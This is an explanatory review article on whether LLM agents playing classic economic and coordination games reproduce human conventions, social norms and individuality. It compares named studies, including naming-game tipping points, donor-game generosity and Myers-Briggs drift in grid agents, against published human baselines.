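# Do language-model agents reproduce human conventions, individuality and play in games?

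## Games, agents and the human results they are compared with

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large body of text and produces new text piece by piece. Researchers turn one into an LLM agent by prompting it repeatedly to act in some setting, usually with a record of what has happened so far. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now have these agents play games originally designed for human volunteers, in which players might divide a sum of money, pay into a common pot or agree on a name. They then compare the agents' behaviour with the human results.

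Whether the agents "reproduce" human behaviour is three questions. Does a pattern appear among the agents at all? If so, does it match human data in size and change over time, as well as in general shape? Could researchers use the agents to predict what people would do where no human data exist yet?

Agents that reproduce human conventions may still differ from people in individuality and play. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve models through a set of classic games, for 9,115 runs in all. Groups of agents settled on a common name, as human groups do, the only finding Bin Tareaf graded as robust to changes in the set-up. But the agents agreed quickly in part because they favoured the same names from the start. When each agent saw the list of names in a different order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times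 as long in seven of eight models. In the prisoner's dilemma, another of the games, no model's cooperation rate matched the human range. The agents' success in agreeing on names therefore did not show how closely they would match people in other games, and it would be a poor guide to how a human group behaves when its members start with different favourites.

### How an agent plays

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two parts, the model and a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, reads the answers and keeps track of the state of the game. The model retains nothing between prompts, so an agent's only memory of a game is the text that the harness includes in the prompt.

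A prompt from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, is typical. It starts with the rules: the model is playing with another player, both choose Option J or Option F each round, and each combination of choices earns a stated number of points. It then gives the length of the game, ten rounds, lists both players' choices in rounds one to six, and ends with a request for a choice in round seven. Affonso labelled the options with randomly assigned neutral letters, so the model has no word like "cooperate" to guide its choice. The harness extracts the letter from each player's reply, calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends the prompt for round eight.

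Some harnesses require a fixed answer format. Bin Tareaf's agents had to return a single action and could add a reason, which the program stored but did not use to determine the move. A harness also needs a rule for replies it cannot parse, and that rule can affect the results. In the naming game, Bin Tareaf's program at first replaced such replies with the first name in the list, which pushes the agents that gave them towards the same name. A later control used a random name instead.

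Several settings recur in these studies:

- **Temperature** is a number that sets how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Near zero the model almost always produces the likeliest continuation; higher values make its answers vary more. Bin Tareaf used 0.7 as standard and 0.3 as a variation.
- The **memory window** is the number of past rounds that the harness copies into the prompt. Bin Tareaf's agents normally saw five, and in one variation only two.
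- A **persona** is a description of a character or person in the agent's prompt, anything from one line ("you care about others") to a long interview transcript.

Models also differ in their training. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages. Developers first train a model to continue text from a large general collection, which yields a base model. They then train it on pairs of requests and good answers, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, and usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. A reasoning model is also trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. These differences matter for any comparison with people, because the later stages are meant to make the model behave like a useful assistant rather than a typical human.

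### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both Affonso and Bin Tareaf used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does: 5 against 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 against 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating. In general, the payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's" payoff. Many researchers also require 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

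A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other player defects, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

In the one-shot game the players meet once. In the repeated game they meet for several rounds and can respond to each other's past behaviour. If both players know when the game ends and care only about their own points, backward induction implies that they will defect in every round. In a ten-round game, both defect in round ten, as they would in a one-shot game, because no round follows it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires each player to be certain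 that the other reasons the same way. If there is even a small chance that the other player is committed to tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the opponent's last move), a selfish player has reason to build a reputation by cooperating until near the end.

People cooperate far more than the equilibrium predicts. Affonso gives an average human cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot games, taken from meta-analysis (the pooling of many earlier studies). This is the first of the human anchors, which are published human results, stated as a number or a distribution, against which researchers compare agents. It is a loose anchor because cooperation varies with the payoffs. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people in California make a single choice for real money. They changed only the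 reward for mutual cooperation. As it increased from 3 to 6 dollars (with T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1), cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and then 60%.

An old index, (R − P)/(T − S), divides the gain from mutual cooperation by the full range of payoffs. It is 0.4 for the table above, which falls between the values for the California games that produced cooperation rates of 34% and 51%. The index is only a rough guide, since games with the same value can produce different rates.

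Researchers also disagree about which feature of the payoffs matters most. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that the risk of cooperating alone best explains the variation in cooperation across one-shot games. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed only the games in Mengel's data that met both of the conditions above and found that the effect of risk was no longer significant. In their own experiments, the most robust result was that people cooperate more when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is larger. A model that cooperates half the time is therefore well above the average of 37%, but its rate is not unusual compared with that of people who faced generous payoffs.

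Results from repeated games need a different human baseline from one-shot results. Human cooperation typically declines over the rounds and, according to Affonso, ends between 10% and 20% in the last one. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the set-up of the repeated game affects how much people cooperate at the start, contrary to what backward induction predicts. Affonso nonetheless compares the one-shot figure of 37% with cooperation rates from models that played repeated games, where they had reasons to cooperate that one-shot players lack.

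### Public goods

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Bin Tareaf's version, four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and choose how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group gains 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. If all four do that, each ends the round with 20 points, compared with 32 if they all contribute everything.

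People typically begin by contributing about half of what they have and give less as the rounds go on. Affonso reports that people contribute an average of 37.7% of their endowment over a whole game. Contributions decline because of conditional cooperation, meaning that many people give more when others have given more and less when others have given less. The average alone cannot show this, because a player who gives 38% in every round, whatever the others do, would have almost the same average.

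A second version adds punishment. After each round, players may spend points to reduce others' points, removing three for each one spent. In the last round, a punisher loses points and gains nothing in return, so backward induction rules out punishment in that round and then in every earlier one. Human players do punish low contributors, however, and in a 2000 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, the option to punish kept contributions up. Bin Tareaf takes the human figure for this version from that experiment alone and labels it as such.

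### Dividing money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, neither gets anything. Under backward induction, a selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest one possible. A 50–50 split is also a Nash equilibrium if the responder would refuse anything less, because the proposer then cannot gain by lowering the offer. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because a selfish responder would accept a low offer once it was made.

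Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The researchers excluded studies in which players only imagined the money, which matters for a comparison with LLM agents, whose points have no monetary value. Still, larger sums lowered human offers only slightly, but they made responders less willing to refuse.

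In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the division. A selfish dictator therefore keeps everything, and fear of rejection cannot explain why a dictator gives. Bin Tareaf uses average giving of 28% as the human benchmark. The figure comes from Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a meta-study of more than a hundred experiments. Roughly a third of dictators give nothing, and the rest give well over 28% on average.

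In the trust game, a sender passes on any part of an endowment, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns as much as they like. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. People send about half, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. A sender who starts with 100 points and passes on 50 therefore gets back about 55, a gain of only about 5 points. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people send depends on whether they are playing with a simulated partner. Results from games between people may therefore be the wrong baseline for a study that pairs people with agents.

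### Coordinating and guessing

Battle of the Sexes is a game in which the players' interests partly align. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. Say each gets 2 points for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. Both ways of meeting are Nash equilibria, and neither player can single one out by reasoning about self-interest. There is also a poor equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite two times in three, so they meet only four times in nine. When the game repeats, the pair can take turns, which is fair and ensures they always meet, but only if both alternate in the same order. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that turn small payoff tables like this one into written prompts.

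*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game designed to show how far people think ahead about each other. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best answer to 20 is 19, the best answer to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best answer is 20 again, so for any pair of fixed choices, at least one player would do better by switching.

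The only symmetric equilibrium is a random mixture, and it is easy to work out. Asking for 20 earns 20 for certain, so each other number that players use must also earn 20 on average. Asking for 19 does so if the other player picks 20 with a probability of 1 in 20, because 19 + 20 × 0.05 = 20. Asking for 18 does so if the other picks 19 with a probability of 10%, and the percentages go on rising by five at each step, up to 25% for 16. That leaves 25% for 15, and any lower number would earn less than 20 on average. Here is that mixture beside the choices of 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University:

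| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

The most common choice was 17, three steps down from 20. Almost all the students who chose 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice as a chain of such steps, which economists call level-k reasoning. Those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed. The human result used for comparison is the whole distribution of choices, which is harder to match by accident than an average.

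In the beauty contest, a larger group faces a similar problem. Everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67. If everyone sees that, nobody guesses above 67 and the target cannot exceed 44. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leaves 0 as the only equilibrium. People typically guess around 37 in the first round, and 0 would usually lose. The human figure is close to 33, the best guess for someone who expects the others to average 50 and reasons one step from there.

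### Whose behaviour the anchors record

Most of these numbers come from students, largely in Western countries. In the ultimatum meta-analysis, 28 of the 75 results are from the United States, far more than from any other country, and 64% of the results are from groups of mainly economics or business students. Mengel writes in a summary for the LSE that the prisoner's dilemma data come from only six countries.

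The human results depend on which people were tested. Gächter and colleagues gave the same eight dilemmas to students in Nottingham and to workers on Amazon's online job platform, Mechanical Turk. Cooperation rates across the games ranged from 28% to 49% among the students and from 40% to 60% among the workers. Average ultimatum offers also vary, and Oosterbeek and colleagues cite 26% in a small experiment in Peru and 51% in another in Japan. They had no figures for how much offers varied within each experiment because most papers did not report them. An agent that offers 40% has matched an average over mostly student groups, and may resemble few of the individuals in them.

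### Conventions and social norms

Games differ in the kind of shared behaviour they can reveal. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), started from situations in which people want to match one another and can do so in more than one way. A convention is a shared way of acting that everyone expects, though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the left is the standard example. Once drivers expect each other to keep left, each wants to do so even without enforcement.

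A social norm has to hold even when people are tempted to break it. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri describes it as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe two things: that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Many will stop following it if they lose either belief. Paying into a common pool can be a norm in this sense, because each player would gain by not paying.

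To show that agents have a convention, researchers need a stable common choice, evidence that the agents expect it of each other, and some reason to think the group could have settled on another. To show a norm, they also need a rule that requires agents to give something up, and signs that agents expect others to disapprove of breaking it. High contributions in a public goods game are not enough to show a norm, since a model might contribute regardless of what anyone else does or thinks. In the naming game, randomly paired players try to pick the same name, and human groups reliably end up with a common one. The game tests for conventions rather than norms, because players have no incentive to pick a different name from their partner's.

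## The case that agent populations form conventions of their own

On this view, a group of LLM agents can settle on a shared way of acting that nobody wrote into a prompt and that tests of a single agent would not easily predict. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) make the strongest case for it in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They used the naming game, which researchers had already modelled mathematically and studied in a series of human experiments.

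### The classical naming game

Baronchelli and four colleagues introduced the simplest version of the game in 2006, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Simulated players try to agree on a name for one object, and all of them start with an empty list of names. At each step the program picks two players at random, one as speaker and one as hearer, and applies three rules:

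1. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer already has that name, both players delete every other name from their lists.
3. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it.

A run with four players might go like this:

| Step | Speaker, hearer and name | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B, "zib" | zib | zib | – | – |
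| 2 | C to D, "tok" | zib | zib | tok | tok |
| 3 | B to C, "zib" | zib | zib | tok, zib | tok |
| 4 | D to A, "tok" | zib, tok | zib | tok, zib | tok |
| 5 | A to C, "zib" | zib | zib | zib | tok |
| 6 | B to D, "zib" | zib | zib | zib | tok, zib |
| 7 | C to D, "zib" | zib | zib | zib | zib |

Luck at step 5 largely settled the outcome. A had both names and could as easily have said "tok". A, C and D would then have been left with only "tok", and it would probably have won. The rules treat all names alike, but the group ends up with one of them, which physicists call symmetry breaking.

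*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes the same phases in large groups. Players first invent names, about one for every two players. The names then spread and players' lists of names grow, until one name takes over quite suddenly. The number of interactions needed for consensus grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of players. Doubling the group therefore requires about 2.8 times as many interactions in total, but only about 1.4 times as many per player.

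### What human groups did

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a version of the game with volunteers from the web. The players in each pair saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. Each earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they did not, but no balance could fall below zero. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know how many other people were playing.

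The result depended on who could meet whom. In groups of 24 where each person could meet only four others, rival names became common in different parts of the network and none spread to everyone. The most popular name reached a third of the group on average. When anyone could meet anyone, people matched less often at first because they rarely met the same partner twice. But one name then spread to over 60% of the group by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 and 96 also reached consensus when anyone could meet anyone.

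To test whether groups agreed simply because some names were already popular, Centola and Baronchelli ran trials in which people chose from an arbitrary list of ten names, in a different random order for each person. The results were indistinguishable from those of the other trials.

A second experiment, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), tested how firmly a group holds to its name. Ten groups of 20 to 30 people, 194 in all, first settled on a name. The researchers then added a committed minority of people who worked for them and always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the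 other, where it had just one more member.

The 25% figure fits a simple model in which each player picks the name that would have earned them the most over the past rounds they remember. The model reproduced 80% of people's choices when it assumed that players remember roughly 9 to 13 rounds. With shorter memories it predicts a lower tipping point, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Later human experiments by Andreoni and others (2021), cited in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), showed that measurable features of a population can predict where its tipping point lies.

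### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Ashery and colleagues replaced the people with LLM agents. Their standard population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. In each interaction the program picked two agents at random and asked each for a letter. It gave both 100 points if they matched and took 50 from both if they did not. Each agent's prompt showed both players' choices and the points from its last five interactions. The program reshuffled the letters for each agent every time, so no letter had the advantage of always coming first.

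The prompt described a 100-round partnership game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", without mentioning a population, and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. The program changed the partner each time but always labelled it Player 2. An agent therefore could not aim for agreement across the group, and earned no points for it. The model also had to answer before explaining, so that the explanation could not influence the choice.

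The four models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. Populations of each model reached consensus. Matches were rare at first and several letters competed, then one quickly took over, much as in the classical model. Llama 2 took longer than the other three, which had a shared name by about population round 15 (a unit that scales with the number of agents).

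Agents may not need rewards to form a convention. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a version without points in which 24 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o still settled on one of three names. The researchers attribute this to drift, in which chance differences in early choices influence later ones, and they found that larger populations suppress drift.

Ashery and colleagues also ran larger versions with Llama 3 only, using up to 200 agents or all 26 letters. The 200-agent populations reached consensus in about as many population rounds as the smaller ones. The 26-letter result is weaker evidence for a convention, because the agents might have agreed without influencing each other. When the list included "A", Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose it even before they had any memory of the game, and the populations settled on "A".

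A convention requires players to expect the shared choice from each other, and the evidence for this is better for humans than for agents. In a survey after the 2015 game, every respondent from the fully mixed groups knew which name was the most popular. Ashery and colleagues quizzed their agents about the rules, the history and the scores, but not about what other players would do. Most models answered well. The agents' choices suggest that they predict a partner's next move from past ones. However, their prompt mentioned only one partner, so they had no basis for expecting anything of a group.

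(Critics object that the models may have read about such experiments during training, which the team disputes in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).)

### Collective bias

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. If the letters were interchangeable, each should have won about equally often.

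Ashery and colleagues tested whether individual agents preferred those letters from the start by collecting thousands of first choices from agents with empty memories. With the ten-letter list, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did favour some letters. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference, yet their populations had favourites too. The researchers use the term "collective bias" for a population's tendency towards one option when its members, tested alone, show no preference.

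They traced the origin of this collective bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a significant first-choice preference for either letter, but M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. The Llama 3 result is the most striking because its agents' first choices leaned slightly towards Q. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M became the convention in 26 runs and Q in 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the evidence for collective bias in Claude's two-letter game is weak.

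The bias enters through the way an agent responds to its memory. After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents followed a simple rule: they kept their letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. This rule treats Q and M almost equally. The difference appears at the third choice. For an agent that treats the letters as mere labels, swapping Q and M throughout its memory should swap them in its choice and leave the probabilities unchanged. Here are two memories that are mirror images, each with two failed rounds:

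| First round (own letter, partner's) | Second round (own letter, partner's) | Probability of switching to the partner's latest letter |
|---|---|---|
| M, Q | Q, M | 0.848 (to M) |
| Q, M | M, Q | 0.451 (to Q) |

The agent readily switched to M but switched to Q less than half the time, though it should have been equally likely to switch to either. Averaged over the likely memories, the probability of choosing M was 0.508 at the first choice, 0.487 at the second and 0.563 at the third. That small lead then grows because when more agents choose M, more of the matches are on M, and agents rarely abandon a letter that has just matched.

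This makes collective bias easier to explain. "Unbiased when tested alone" means unbiased with an empty memory. The uneven response to the two memories above is a property of a single agent, so researchers could measure it by giving one agent invented histories. A follow-up study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), comes close to doing this. It represents each agent as a set of probabilities, one for each possible memory, and this simplified model closely reproduces the dynamics of real LLM populations.

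Interaction still matters because it determines which memories arise and how often. At the second choice, Llama 3.1 leaned towards Q on average, if anything, so a prediction based on that choice would have been wrong. Ashery and colleagues warn that a developer who checks a model for bias with single questions would also miss the tendency.

Llama 3 populations still favoured one option under two differently worded prompts, and when random six-character strings replaced the letters. The base version of Llama 3.1 also developed a bias, as its probability of choosing one of two random strings rose from 0.506 with an empty memory to 0.630 after one interaction. But the strength of the bias depended on the names. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

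Nobody has established whether human groups have this kind of bias. Ashery and colleagues say it appears to be specific to LLMs and call for tests with people.

### How many committed agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues then repeated the committed-minority experiment. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, so the population began in full agreement, and added agents that always gave the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent interactions were matches again. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned it.

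| Model | To overturn agreement on M | To overturn agreement on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that its populations switched from Q to M even though every agent remembered only successful rounds on Q and none was pushing for M.

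It is therefore hard to call M a convention among Llama 3.1 agents, because the alternative, Q, did not last. Llama 3 populations also chose M in all 40 runs, but those that started on Q stayed there, so either letter could be a stable convention even though only M arose on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the definition best, because some of its populations settled on M and others on Q, they kept whichever letter they had, and overturning either letter took an equally large minority.

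Claude's 21% is also close to the human 25%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The agents remembered five rounds, while the people's behaviour suggested a memory of about twelve, and the human model predicts a lower tipping point for shorter memories. In the human experiment, success meant that more than half of the other players had switched, a weaker requirement than 95% agreement. The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable with one another either, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds and the researchers ran each Llama 3 test three times, compared with ten for the other models.

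*Indirect tipping* (2026) describes experiments in which the critical mass of committed agents varied with the size of the population as well as with the model and the pair of names. It could differ substantially from run to run in small populations and settled at a fixed value only in large ones. A percentage measured with 24 agents is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many committed agents could sway thousands.

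These differences from people do not count against the main claim of Ashery and colleagues, who write that they do not treat agents as proxies for human participants. They studied how populations of communicating agents behave, partly because companies are beginning to deploy them. The 2% threshold is therefore a finding about the security of Llama 3 agents, whether or not any human group would give way so easily.

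### Rules that cost something

Several studies look for social norms, which the naming game cannot test, and they differ in how much of the norm the researchers supplied.

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) placed ten agents in and around a café for two simulated days in Smallville, a simulated town where LLM agents plan their days, move around and talk. Some agents' personas favoured smoking in public, loud talk or tipping, and others opposed these behaviours. Three agents were "norm entrepreneurs" whose personas favoured "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public", and two of them also favoured tipping.

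The harness caused much of the spread of these norms. It had the model turn the entrepreneurs' personas into explicit rules, each with an importance score. When an entrepreneur saw someone break a rule, it always started a conversation. After each conversation, the harness prompted the listener to identify any rule it had heard and checked that the rule did not conflict with rules the listener already held. It then told the listener to keep its accepted rules in mind when planning and acting.

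In all five runs, every agent had accepted and was following the smoking and noise rules by the end of the second day. One agent, Carlos, began as a habitual indoor smoker. When a neighbour complained, he put out his cigarette, but he lit another twelve minutes later. An entrepreneur then told him that the café prohibited smoking. By the second day he had stopped smoking indoors and was reminding another agent of the rule.

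Carlos gave up something his persona wanted and corrected someone else, which are both signs of a norm. But the researchers had written the content of the norm into three personas, and the prompts told agents to look for rules and consider them. The experiment shows that norms can spread between agents under those conditions, but not that agents would invent them. Tipping, for example, began with five agents in favour and five against, and it won in all five runs, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the two entrepreneurs on its side. They do, however, report one rule, "maintain a healthy environment", that became common although it was in nobody's persona and no entrepreneur had started with it. It resembles the ban on smoking, so it may be a generalisation of a rule the researchers supplied.

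### Generosity across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, left the norm out of the prompt and had twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the program pairs the agents and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient gets double that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each donor would do better in that round by giving nothing. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit from giving only if a reputation for generosity brings gifts from others.

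So that agents could have reputations, each donor's prompt listed how much the recipient had given when it was last the donor, how much that earlier recipient had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent could therefore tell whether a player who gave little had been dealing with a generous partner or a stingy one. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations.

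Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became more generous over the generations in three of five runs. The average first-generation gift was 50%, 53% and 54% of the donor's units in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold to grow, though five runs are too few to locate one. GPT-4o populations became slightly less generous in all five runs. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose and then collapsed in several runs.

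The researchers also let donors give up units to remove twice as many from a recipient. This option tended to help Claude populations, which used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Generosity in the successful runs is a better candidate than Smallville's smoking ban for a norm that arose among agents. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maximise its own units but did not tell it to be generous. The agents' strategies made their gifts depend on how recipients had treated others, as a norm with sanctions would require. But the researchers did supply the conditions. They told agents that the best-performing half would survive, and they chose the information about past gifts so that agents could form a norm of punishing the ungenerous.

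The rise in generosity may also have a simpler explanation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little kinder when rewriting it, generosity would rise over the generations even if the richest agents had no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, which they could not exclude, and propose testing new agents against a fixed population.

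*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an effect could be in a different task. Populations of twenty agents solved arithmetic problems, and new agents replaced those that failed, using rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control condition, the program removed agents at random, so success made no difference, but accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, about half as much. With only ten runs, the change in the control condition was not statistically significant, but a donor-game study without this control cannot show how much of the generosity comes from selection.

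### Agent-only platforms

Since early 2026, researchers have also been able to study agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where agents post, comment and vote while people are meant only to watch. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later figure of over two million registered agents.

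Two studies report signs of norms on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (2026) used automated clustering to show that most of the site's communities have recurring types of post, and found that agents object in words when a post breaks the pattern. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts instructing other agents to do something were common, and that the risky ones were more likely to draw replies that enforced a norm. The paper calls this evidence of "rudimentary normative behaviors".

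*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is more sceptical. It notes that the site's network has the short chains of contact typical of human social networks, but that systems with no meaningful social life can have them too. Interaction on Moltbook lacks sustained exchange and may be a thin imitation of human social media.

Nobody can yet say whether the Moltbook norms arose on the site. No experimenter controls the agents' prompts. Developers also train models to warn people about dangerous instructions, so an agent that had never visited Moltbook might write the same warning if shown the same post. Recurring types of post could likewise come from a community's topic, since agents that discuss trading will tend to write similar things. Researchers could distinguish local norms from these other influences by moving agents between communities on the same topic and checking whether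 they adopt the new community's customs.

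## The case that agents develop distinct individuality

Agents that agree on a name may still differ in other ways. The case for individuality combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that identical agents become different through interaction, and the second is that an agent given a persona keeps it and acts on it. Keeping a persona does not support the first claim, because the persona comes from the researchers' prompt, and agents that become different through interaction may never develop a lasting character.

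### Ten agents on an empty grid

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) started with ten agents that had no personas or memories, placed at random on a 50-by-50 grid. All ten ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from July 2023. At each of 100 steps, the researchers prompted every agent for a message, a summary of its situation and a move. The summary became the agent's memory at the next step, and the message went to any agent within five squares. At the start, the agents' prompts differed only in name and position.

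The grid was empty, but the agents soon invented things in it. At step 4 an agent mentioned a nearby cave system in a message. At step 10 Agent 0 proposed a search for hidden treasure, and six steps later it described trees that formed a pattern "almost like a map". By step 100 it had recorded an alliance of ten treasure hunters in its memory. Takata and colleagues found that these inventions clustered in space, with one group of agents writing about caves and hills and another about treasure and trees. Hashtags also spread between agents. Agent 0 wrote "#cooperation" at step 1, Agent 1 copied it, and Agent 8 began using it after joining them.

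Shared stories of this kind distinguish groups rather than individuals. For individual differences, the researchers relied mainly on the Myers-Briggs test, which uses 93 two-option questions to assign one letter on each of four scales. At step 0, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. At step 100 there were four ISTJ, three ENTJ and one each of ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Counting the letters separately makes the change easier to judge:

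| Scale | Step 0 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (E) / introversion (I) | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Sensing (S) / intuition (N) | 0 / 10 | 7 / 3 |
| Thinking (T) / feeling (F) | 1 / 9 | 8 / 2 |
| Judging (J) / perceiving (P) | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

The agents became more different from one another on the first two scales. On the third, most of them switched from F to T, so the group remained almost as uniform as before. Their results on the fourth scale did not change.

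The agents' initial scores were close to 50% on the same three scales that changed. With about 23 questions per scale, one or two different answers can change a letter for an agent that starts at the boundary. Takata and colleagues suggest that the ENTJ agents had become leader-like and the ISTJ agents follower-like, but they took those descriptions from the test and did not check who led whom. Psychologists also dispute the test's reliability and validity. Krabbe and Shi (2026) acknowledge this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* and use the test's types only as labels for styles of dialogue.

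Some difference between the agents was almost certain, because by step 100 each prompt contained a different memory, and a model given ten different texts will rarely produce ten identical sets of answers. At step 0, when the prompts were nearly the same, eight of the ten agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions. The question is whether the later differences amount to more than the effect of giving the same model different text.

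### What happened without messages

Takata and colleagues ran their simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, including a control range of zero, at which agents received no messages from each other. Agents developed more personality types when they could exchange messages than when they could not, which supports the claim that interaction matters. But the researchers show the types only as pie charts and do not test the difference statistically.

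ENTJ was the most common type at every range, including zero. The model with an empty memory is almost always INFJ, so the isolated agents at range zero must have changed type too. An agent that rewrites its own memory a hundred times can apparently change considerably without contact with other agents, and much of that change is in the same direction for all of them.

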